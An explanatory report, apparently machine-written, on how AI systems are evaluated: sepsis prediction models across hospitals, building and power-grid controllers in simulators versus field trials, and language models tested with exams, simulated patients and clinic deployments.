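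One of the Michigan researchers said that the team and Epic had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Later work suggests that the definition of sepsis can explain a fair amount of such a disagreement. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite another hospital that tested Epic's first model using diagnosis codes to define sepsis and got an AUROC of 0.83. They also compared three standard definitions on a newer Epic model, using the same patients and the same scores. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition behind US hospital quality reports,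 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. Changing only the definition moved the result by up to 0.09, which is less than the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's.

Timing probably accounts for more of it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) took each patient's highest score from the first Epic model in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and changed only the cutoff time after which they ignored scores.

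| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until staff first ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Both Epic's reported figures and Michigan's 0.63 fall within this range. The 0.87 has little clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis. Even the 0.62 overstates the model's usefulness, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score and trigger an alarm that gave the doctor no new information.

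Epic's model also had less information to work with before the first order, so its worse performance there does not show that it only copied doctors. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at that point, compared with 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so much of the loss probably comes from having to predict earlier. The rest is consistent with a model that relied on clinicians' suspicions. Whatever the cause, Epic's model could not identify patients with sepsis before their doctors acted, which was its main purpose.

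### Epic's newer model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, unlike the first version, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Andrew Wong, who led the critical 2021 study, also led the largest independent test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The AUROC for whole stays ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had found 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results supported the company's figures.

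Wong and colleagues ran the old model silently on the same patients, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84. The new model did better at every site and threshold. It also largely avoided the old model's worst problem, because its AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. On the usual research definition, they found no decline when they stopped at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. Stopping at the first lactate order, however, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

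Staff would still see many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert in the four-system study developed sepsis at some point in their stay. When the prediction covered only the next four hours, 2% to 4% of alerts were correct, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The whole-stay figures suit a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients to observe more closely, while the four-hour figures are better for judging an alarm that calls a nurse to the bedside.

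Three studies have now scored the new model both ways.

| Study | Tuned locally | AUROC, one score per stay | AUROC, individual predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest result, from a silent test of the model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. For patients with sepsis, the researchers first used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to assign them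 a high score and made it look better. In Berlin, by contrast, the patients without sepsis had the longer records. When the researchers counted individual predictions instead, the number of false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alarms. The AUROC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute the system just before the patient becomes ill, so a hospital's choice of this setting can remove most of a model's value.

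It isn't clear why the Boston-area result for individual predictions is so much lower than the other two. These hospitals had not tuned the model, which may explain part of the gap. The calculation also differed, because Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others who had been in the hospital equally long. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of arrival. Pooling all hours may therefore raise a model's AUROC because the model can distinguish new arrivals from patients who have been stable for days.

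The favorable studies also have weaknesses. The new model is unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the published AUROC doesn't reflect the model's inability to warn about them. Staff at the four systems could also see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so a large distortion is unlikely.

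A published result may describe an older version of a model than the one a hospital uses. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, that used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Applying the original version's 0.63 to the new version would underestimate the new version's performance, but the older evidence still describes the software that the second group uses.

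### How much performance a new hospital costs

Several reviews have tried to measure how much performance a model typically loses at a new hospital, and the most careful estimate is fairly small. Rockenschaub and colleagues collected 572 studies of models that predict sudden deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 tested the model on data from another hospital. In those 84, the average AUROC was 0.037 lower on the outside data, a smaller drop than the reviewers had expected from earlier work.

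Although the average loss was 0.037, almost half of the models lost more than 0.05, one lost 0.391, and a few improved. A model that improves at a new hospital has usually been tested on an easier mix of patients there, so these cases lower the average loss without showing that models work well across hospitals. Developers who test their models elsewhere may also build more robust ones than developers who don't. Of the studies that tested models externally, 83% used one or both of the same two public US datasets, so the average is weak evidence of how much a model would lose at, for example, a small hospital in another country.

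The size of the loss in Berlin does not seem typical. When members of the same research group earlier moved sepsis models from MIMIC-IV to other datasets, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.10. The largest drop was on another US dataset, which suggests that differences in patients, record-keeping and definitions matter more than whether the data come from another country.

A newer meta-analysis shows that an average is a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one hospital. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies and got an AUROC of 0.913. They also calculated that a comparable model in a new setting would probably score between 0.660, close to Epic's first model, and 0.983, which is nearly perfect. Models that predicted more than four hours ahead had a higher pooled score than those with a shorter horizon, 0.926 against 0.894,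 though the Berlin team generally found that a single model scored lower the further ahead it predicted. The difference between the two groups of papers more likely reflects their patients and methods than any advantage in predicting earlier, and Lee and colleagues caution that it does not show one horizon to be better.

Some sepsis models keep their performance at other hospitals. Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch for its emergency department. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later study of the model at Summa Health, a community health system. The study covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, and the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

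The setting probably helped, because emergency departments see everything from sprained ankles to organ failure, and many of those patients are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, the individual predictions of Epic's newer model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. The choice of patients also affected scores for whole stays. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters, about two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

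A model can also do poorly on outside data because the patients differ from those it was designed for. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* describes a model for patients who spend a long time in intensive care. It scored 0.753 on such patients but 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, on outside data from acutely ill patients. A more general model by the same researchers scored almost the same on the internal test, 0.754, but 0.655 on the outside data. The internal scores did not reveal this difference. A hospital with only long-stay patients might still prefer the specialized model, since it did better on the researchers' full set of such patients.

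Even a model that ranks patients well at several hospitals may need a different alarm threshold at each. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's newer model, the University of Michigan would need to set the threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, its staff would get fewer alarms, but the model would miss more than 40% of sepsis cases. A hospital can find its own threshold with a silent trial.

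## Simulated buildings, synthetic power grids and partial field trials

Researchers can score sepsis models and AI weather forecasts on old records because the predictions don't change what happened. Old records are much less useful for testing a system that controls something. If a new controller would have turned off a building's heating at 3 pm, the records can't show how cold the rooms would have become, because the old controller left the heating on. Researchers have to let the new controller run a real building or power grid, or build a simulator that calculates how one would respond.

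Most researchers test their controllers in simulators. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of 2,892 papers on two advanced methods of controlling heating and cooling focused on tests in real buildings. A field test takes money, time and the owner's permission, while a simulator can run through a whole winter quickly without leaving anyone cold if the controller makes mistakes. The case for simulation is even stronger with power grids, where a bad decision could cause a blackout and regulations keep detailed data secret. These are good reasons to start in a simulator, but savings may be much larger in a simulated building than in a real one.

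### Two ways to control a building

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the building to plan ahead. The controller takes the current temperatures, the weather forecast and the electricity prices, and looks for the cheapest plan for the next several hours. In a simple version, it chooses the heating in each hour to

minimize the sum of (electricity price × electricity used), while keeping every room within its temperature limits.

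A model predictive control (MPC) system carries out only the first step of its plan, then measures the temperatures again and makes a new plan, usually within an hour, so it can correct for a wrong forecast. It might heat an office before dawn, when electricity is cheap, and let the warm walls and floors release their heat during the expensive morning hours. MPC doesn't require machine learning, although some versions use it to fit their model of the building to data.

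Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. A program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favor the actions that lead to the highest total. The reward might rise when energy costs fall and drop when rooms get too cold. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives 24 steps later counts for only 8% of its value. An untrained program would make many bad choices in a real building, so researchers usually train it in a simulator first. Building that simulator can take as much work as building the model for MPC, which is work that RL was supposed to avoid.

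*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning (RL) program that saved money in a simulator but not on the real system. Over 90 simulated days, its operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 18% less than the 8.8 cents for a controller with fixed rules. Over three days on the real system, RL cost 8.6 cents and the fixed rules cost 8.3. Three days are too few to show that RL was worse, but the real test does not support the 18% saving, even though the researchers had calibrated their simulator.

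In both settings, the program kept switching the energy storage between charging and discharging, never used one of the heat and power units, and didn't take advantage of changing energy prices. The researchers think this was partly because the program had no forecasts and its discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards. The cost figure alone looked excellent, but anyone who checked the program's actions in the simulator could have seen the problem.

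### What simulators leave out

Real buildings have broken equipment, unreliable data links and staff who change things for their own reasons. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, describes four MPC demonstrations that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led in California between 2022 and 2025. In a large office, compressors failed in two of the four rooftop cooling units, and the controller compensated by drawing in more cool air at night. Then, during a wildfire, staff closed the outside-air dampers, so the controller could no longer use that air for cooling.

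One of the paper's tables lists the wildfire response as automatic, but according to the fuller account, researchers quickly wrote and installed a "smoke mode". This still counts in MPC's favor, because they could change the controller's instructions without rebuilding it. But a building without researchers on call might have been left with a controller that planned to use air it couldn't get. A simulator includes a closed damper or a faulty sensor only if somebody thinks to add it.

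Data links caused more frequent trouble. A lost internet connection, a server restart or a change to another company's software could cut off the measurements that the controller needed. The teams also struggled with poor documentation of the existing controls, which is common in older buildings, where equipment has often been replaced several times. Someone may have to work out which sensor belongs to which room before an advanced controller can work, whereas a simulated building comes with every sensor correctly labeled.

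Many building operators had never seen such controls before and worried that a program's adjustments could trigger widespread mechanical failures. It was also unclear who would be responsible if that happened. Designing a model predictive control (MPC) system for one of the sites took weeks to months, and highly trained researchers often had to watch over it afterward. Pritoni and colleagues call this dependence on experts the "PhD-in-the-loop" problem.

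### How field trials can exaggerate savings

Testing in a real building solves some of these problems, but the result still depends on how researchers measure the savings. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that reported 206 field tests, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. They compared the tests using an average that gives more weight to longer ones:

average saving = sum of (saving × days) / sum of days

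A 60-day test therefore counts twelve times as much as a five-day test.

Every reported saving depends on an estimate of how much energy the building would have used with its old controller. The better method is to run the old controller in the same building at another time and adjust for the weather. In 54 of the 206 tests, researchers instead compared the new controller's real energy use with a simulation of the old controller. Building models often have errors of 10–20%, about as large as the savings researchers are trying to measure. Researchers also adjust these models by hand, and may unconsciously prefer settings that make the old controller look wasteful. Average reported savings were higher in the tests that used a simulated comparison, but there were too few of these for a reliable statistical test.

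Short tests can also overstate savings because a building stores heat in its walls and floors. Suppose a new controller lets an office cool down during a three-day test. The extra energy the old controller then uses to reheat the building isn't counted against the new one. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. About two-fifths of the tests with a known length lasted less than a week.

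Many researchers also tested new controllers on only part of a building. In commercial buildings, the average reported energy savings were 27% in these partial tests and 13% when the new controller ran the whole building. In homes, the averages were 25% and 23%.

Khabbazi and colleagues then kept only the tests that compared measured energy use, covered all or most of a building and lasted at least a week. This left 53 tests from 30 papers. The other 71% of papers used methods that may give unreliable results, though some may still be right, since the reviewers also dropped tests in very small buildings and tests with incomplete descriptions. Cost savings in the remaining tests averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. This is fairly good evidence that advanced control saves money, but the savings are much smaller than the 57% from short home tests.

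Even when savings are reliable, an owner needs to know the costs to judge whether a system is worth buying, and only 13 of the 104 papers discussed the costs of installing or running one. One team needed 190 engineer-days to set up MPC in a house, and 40 of those would be needed again for each new house. Another team estimated that its controller would recover about €1,200 over ten years in a Danish home, far less than the cost of 40 days of an engineer's time. The economics can be much better in larger buildings. At one commercial site, the MPC equipment cost under $1,000 and paid for itself in 13 months of heating.

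### Savings that come from the room next door

Heat flow between rooms probably explains the difference between 27% and 13%. If a new controller lets one room cool down, heat flows into it through the walls from the warmer rooms around it. The heating in those rooms then uses more energy, which researchers miss if they measure only the controlled room.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, proved a theorem that gives the size of this error. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) It uses thermal conductance, the amount of heat that flows through a wall for each degree of temperature difference. A badly insulated wall has a high conductance. For a controlled room next to one other zone, the temperature follows

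C₁ × dT₁/dt = α₁₀(T₀ − T₁) + α₁₂(T₂ − T₁) + q₁ + w₁

Here T₁ is the temperature of the room, T₀ the temperature outdoors and T₂ the temperature next door. C₁ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, α₁₀ is the room's conductance to the outdoors and α₁₂ is its conductance to the zone next door. The heating system supplies q₁, and the sun, people and electronics supply w₁.

Now suppose the new controller keeps the room x degrees cooler than before, while the zone next door stays at its usual temperature. Once the room has settled at its new temperature, the left side of the equation is zero, and the changes in heating are easy to work out:

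- The room needs (α₁₀ + α₁₂)x less heat.
- The zone next door needs α₁₂x more heat.
- The whole building needs only α₁₀x less heat.

Researchers who look only at the room overestimate the saving by α₁₂x. Dividing this by the true saving gives

relative error = α₁₂ / α₁₀

The full theorem adds up these flows over time, so it also covers a room whose temperature keeps changing. It requires the room to start and end the test at the same temperature as it would have under the old controller. The simple ratio also assumes that heat costs the same in both zones and that its price changes slowly.

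Khabbazi and Kircher illustrate the theorem with a simulated building in Indiana during a five-day cold snap. The controlled room takes up a quarter of the floor area and has two outside walls. Its conductance is 90 watts per degree to the rest of the building and 45 to the outdoors. For each degree that the controller lowers the temperature, the room needs 135 watts less heat but the rest of the building needs 90 watts more, so the true saving is 45 watts.

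| | Cost with old controller | Cost with new controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled room | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

A paper about the room alone would report a saving of $1.83, or 18% of the room's heating bill. The true saving is $0.62, or 6%. The overestimate of $1.21 is 195% of the true saving, close to the 200% expected from the ratio of conductances. The two percentages differ slightly because the price of heat changed during the five days.

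The error depends heavily on where the room is. The next table applies the formula to a square room with the same insulation as in the example, ignoring heat flow through the floor and ceiling.

| Outside walls | Reported saving for every $1 truly saved |
|---|---|
| 4 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.67 |
| 2 | $3.00 |
| 1 | $7.00 |

Khabbazi and Kircher conclude that the entire apparent saving is fictitious if the room has no outside walls. This is right when the price of heat is steady. When the price varies, their full formula includes another term for the money such a room can save by storing heat while it is cheap. The theorem also assumes that the new controller doesn't change the cost of producing each unit of heat. A controller that stops the equipment from heating and cooling the same air, for example, could produce real savings that the theorem doesn't cover.

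The problem seems to be widespread. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings, 46 didn't control the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighboring rooms. Engineers have known about these heat flows since the early 1990s, and in 2002 one team responded by extending its controller to the whole building. Khabbazi and Kircher also offer a formula to correct the reported saving, but it requires the conductances, which are hard to measure accurately. They haven't yet tested it in a real building, so for now controlling the whole building is the safer solution.

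### Language models in building control

Large language models could help with the missing documentation, since they can read manuals, maintenance logs and badly labeled lists of sensors. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reported a pilot in a real building, and two of those described the same trial. No study reported sustained operation. The review rated none of the systems ready for use, three as close to ready and 63 as suitable only for research.

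The reviewers counted a system as ready now only if it had been in sustained or repeated routine use. They found no studies of such use, so the count of zero isn't separate evidence that the systems work badly. The review also left out preprints and companies' own reports, and only one person rated the studies. Most of the models were versions of GPT-4, which are now old. Current models may do these jobs much better, but they still need testing in buildings.

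Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulations. In the most impressive pilot, a language model adjusted the heating and cooling in a real office using sensor data and feedback from the people working there. The reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks are promising, but they come from a single office.

One of the 12 was presented as a field study of a hospital's cooling plant, but its methods section shows that it was run in a simulator calibrated to the plant. The language model saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's control policy. Such a small gain is weak evidence given the usual errors in simulating buildings, though some of those errors would affect both policies equally.

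Language models can also write the simulators. One system cut the time to create a building model from four hours to nine minutes, and all of its files ran successfully. But a file can run with the wrong floor area or heating schedule, and most studies of this kind mainly checked whether the files ran. An engineer who used a faulty model to choose a new heating system could waste a lot of money. Neubauer and colleagues recommend that people review the output, and they see more immediate promise in tasks such as cleaning up sensor names than in letting a language model run a building by itself.

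### Buildings where advanced control worked

The California office with the failed compressors is one of the best examples of advanced control working outside a simulator. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* describes developing and running MPC there from 2020 to 2025, an unusually long period for a field study. The controller used 45% less energy than the building's old rule-based controls when set to maximize efficiency, and it cut annual costs by an estimated 61% when set to respond to changing electricity prices.

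The project ran through all four seasons, equipment failures and a wildfire, so its success can't be due to one mild week. However, much of the energy saving came from reducing simultaneous heating and cooling, which the old controls had used to keep a minority of the offices comfortable. A building without this waste would probably save less. The 61% is also less certain than the 45%, because it is based on experimental prices that the owner didn't pay. The project still depended on specialists after five years, so it is stronger evidence that MPC can work than that an ordinary maintenance team could run it.

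The other California demonstrations also used made-up prices. Across all four, MPC cut the electricity use of the equipment it controlled by 30–80% during six-hour periods of high prices. These reductions were real and could help a strained power grid. Estimated cost savings ranged from about 10% on a university campus and in small commercial buildings to 50–70% in a single-family house, but actual savings would depend on the prices customers pay.

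The most useful comparison for ordinary homes is *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), which tested each method for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana, against a constant thermostat setting. Earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes totalled only 43 days.

| | MPC | RL |
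|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–30.9% | 2.6–38.3% |
| Reports of discomfort | 0 | 3 |
| Estimated work to install in another house | 9 days | 6 days |

Both methods probably saved energy, but the intervals are too wide to show which saved more. RL also kept the house cooler, so some of its saving came from providing less heat, and the residents complained. A simulator could have calculated the lower temperature but not predicted the complaints. RL needed less work partly because the researchers trained it on the house's past data instead of in a simulator, but they still had to modify their original RL method substantially before it would run reliably.

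The 18% saving in one occupied house is smaller than many of the figures from short tests, but it is close to the 16% average cost saving in the more reliable home trials. In terms of energy and comfort, MPC seems nearly ready for use in homes. The remaining obstacle is installation, since few households would pay for nine days of an engineer's time.

### Small test grids and the secrecy of real ones

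A bad decision on a power grid can overload lines and black out a region, which is more serious than the discomfort a bad controller can cause in a house. Operators of high-voltage grids therefore aim to follow the N−1 rule, which requires that the grid can lose any one component without overloading the rest. A model based on the Texas grid has 9,140 lines and transformers and 637 generators, or 9,777 components that could fail. A program that correctly judged 99.9% of these failures would still get about ten wrong.

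Much of the AI research on grids concerns optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest way to run the power plants while meeting demand and keeping every line within its limits. Operators solve it repeatedly as demand changes, and machine learning could give them approximate answers much faster. But Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) point out in *PGLearn* that regulations restrict access to real grid data. A few teams have tested their methods on operators' own data, but they can't publish it for others to check.

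Most researchers start from a public collection with one snapshot of each grid. They create thousands of training examples by changing the demand at each location, and often choose small artificial grids to save computing time. Common test grids have 14, 30 or 118 connection points, called buses, while the Texas model has 6,717 and one based on the US Midwest has 23,643. Klamkin and colleagues call the small grids irrelevant to people in the industry.

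The usual way of changing demand makes the test easier still. Most studies raise or lower the demand at each location independently, so the changes largely cancel out. If n equally large loads each vary at random by up to 20% in either direction, the standard deviation of total demand is

20% / √(3n)

For a grid with 673 loads this is about 0.4%, so total demand almost always stays within about 1% of its average. Demand on a real grid changes far more between night and early evening. A model trained on such data may be very accurate in the test and still fail on a cold evening when many people turn on the heating at once.

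PGLearn, a free collection of grid data, addresses this by also raising or lowering all the loads together. On the same grid, it varies total demand from 70% to 110% of its original level, then adds up to 20% random variation at each location. This is a much better test, but PGLearn's main training and test sets contain only cases where a solver found a solution. It provides the remaining cases separately, which matter because a grid with no workable solution may be one where an operator urgently needs help.

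The standard test grids also rarely include transformers with adjustable voltage, some of the other devices that regulate voltage, or the electronic controls that connect solar panels and batteries, according to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024). All of these are common on real grids. A program trained on grids without them may recommend an action that works in the simulator but causes a voltage problem on a real grid.

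Hassouna and colleagues reviewed papers published from 2020 to May 2024 that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks designed for connected systems such as grids. They concluded that the work was mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Their review covers only one family of methods and stops in 2024, so it can't show how much AI grid operators use today.

Grid operators have helped make the simulated tests more realistic. In 2019, the French operator RTE began promoting a competition called Learn to Run a Power Network, in which programs control a simulated grid. According to *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), later rounds added batteries and required programs to raise an alarm in certain difficult situations. A program that correctly signals when a human operator should step in could be useful even if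 it can't handle every emergency.

In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests with RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. The tests include safety limits and rules of thumb that operators use. A good score on them would be stronger evidence of readiness than a good score on a 14-bus network, but it would still come from a simulator.

Most of this research aims to give operators recommendations and leave the decisions to them, so engineers could test a program more safely in a silent trial, running it on live grid data without anyone acting on its recommendations. The trial would show whether the program copes with late or missing measurements, and engineers could check its recommendations with the operator's own software. They would still need a simulation to estimate how the grid would have responded if someone had followed the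 recommendations.

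## Exam questions and simulated cases in medicine and law

Researchers usually test large language models in medicine and law with exam questions or written cases, which are cheap, safe and easy to score. But a written exam leaves out much of a doctor's or lawyer's job, just as a simulated building leaves out broken sensors. A model can therefore earn a high score without any leaked answers and still be much less useful at work than the score suggests.

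### What an exam score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate problems with construct validity using the bar exam, which most US lawyers must pass before they can practice. The exam is meant to show whether someone is ready to serve clients. Examiners assume that a person who can answer questions about contract law can also use it to help a client. Critics doubt this even for people, because the exam rewards knowledge of the law more than practical skill.

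The assumption is even weaker for a language model, which may have read thousands of similar questions during training. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved most programming contest problems published before its training data ended but failed on later ones, so it had probably memorized at least parts of the solutions. A person with the same score on the older problems could have solved some of the new ones.

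Tests of language models commonly make three substitutions:

- an exam for the job
- a tidy written case for a real person, who may forget a symptom or describe it badly
- the model working alone for the model with its user, who has to supply the facts and decide what to do with the answer

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with questions from licensing exams. Studies published since then may use real patient data more often.

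### Microsoft's simulated patients

One of the most impressive recent results in diagnosis avoids exam questions but still uses written cases. Microsoft researchers described the system behind it, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Most earlier medical models received all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, but MAI-DxO has to request them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to revise the diagnosis as results come in.

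The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and on a second group of emergency cases closer to what hospitals usually see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
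| Emergency department | 80% | 47% |

This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam. Deciding what to ask is a large part of a doctor's job, and the researchers also estimated the cost of the medical tests, so a system couldn't do well on every measure by ordering all of them. A version designed to save money still diagnosed 81% of the hard cases correctly.

Most of the lead over physicians seems to come from the underlying language model rather than the simulated panel. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a version of the research, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel, while physicians averaged 20%. The panel's clearest contribution was cutting the estimated cost of testing by more than half.

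In the simulation, software that holds the full case file takes the patient's place, so every question gets a clear, immediate answer. A real patient with chest pain may not remember when it started, and a scan may take until the next day. The hard cases also overrepresent unusual diseases. All 304 patients had something interesting enough for a medical journal, whereas a family doctor mostly sees common complaints, many of which clear up on their own. A system that is good at suspecting rare diseases might send many of these people for unnecessary tests, and the 304 cases can't show how often that would happen.

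The emergency results are probably closer to what a hospital could expect. MAI-DxO led the physicians by 33 points on those cases, compared with at least 47 on the hard cases, mostly because the physicians did better. But the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could call in a hospital, and neither set of cases measured treatment or patients' health. The title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), claims much more than these results support.

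Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* paper, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model, partly on records of real patients from the hospital's emergency department. They asked the model for a diagnosis at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. It matched and often outperformed doctors.

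Real records are stronger evidence than journal cases because nobody wrote them to teach a lesson. But they still make the task easier for the model, because a nurse or doctor had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down. Models that predict court decisions from the judge's account of the facts get similar help.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have no nurse to sort out the facts first. In a 2025 randomized study of large language models (LLMs), *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some participants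 used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. Many left out important details when they described the problem. Others received a mix of good and bad suggestions and picked the wrong one. A developer who tested only the models would have expected users to identify nearly three times as many conditions correctly.

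The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might give a fuller account or take more care over the answer. The three models are also old. But the large gap between the first and second rows is a good reason to test chatbots with people, especially since Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures.

Simulated patients can be misleading partly because many follow a script. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes July 2026 tests of three models chosen to resemble the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. In most runs, the patient's messages were fixed in advance. Such a patient eventually reveals the decisive fact whether or not the model asks for it, so a model that never asks can do as well as one that does. The researchers therefore repeated two cases, about vomiting and calf pain,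 with a patient whose replies depended on the model's questions.

The scripted patients also announced that they were about to do something unsafe, to test whether the models would correct them. Exams rarely test this, because their questions don't usually come from someone with a bad plan. However, each case ran only once per model and condition, and a chatbot can answer the same message well one time and badly the next.

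### Language models in working clinics

Some of the most useful evidence comes from clinics where health workers used a language model with real patients. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must read before continuing. An earlier version worked only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

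*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool. Independent physicians read notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer for every 14 visits, a large benefit if the notes accurately reflect the care.

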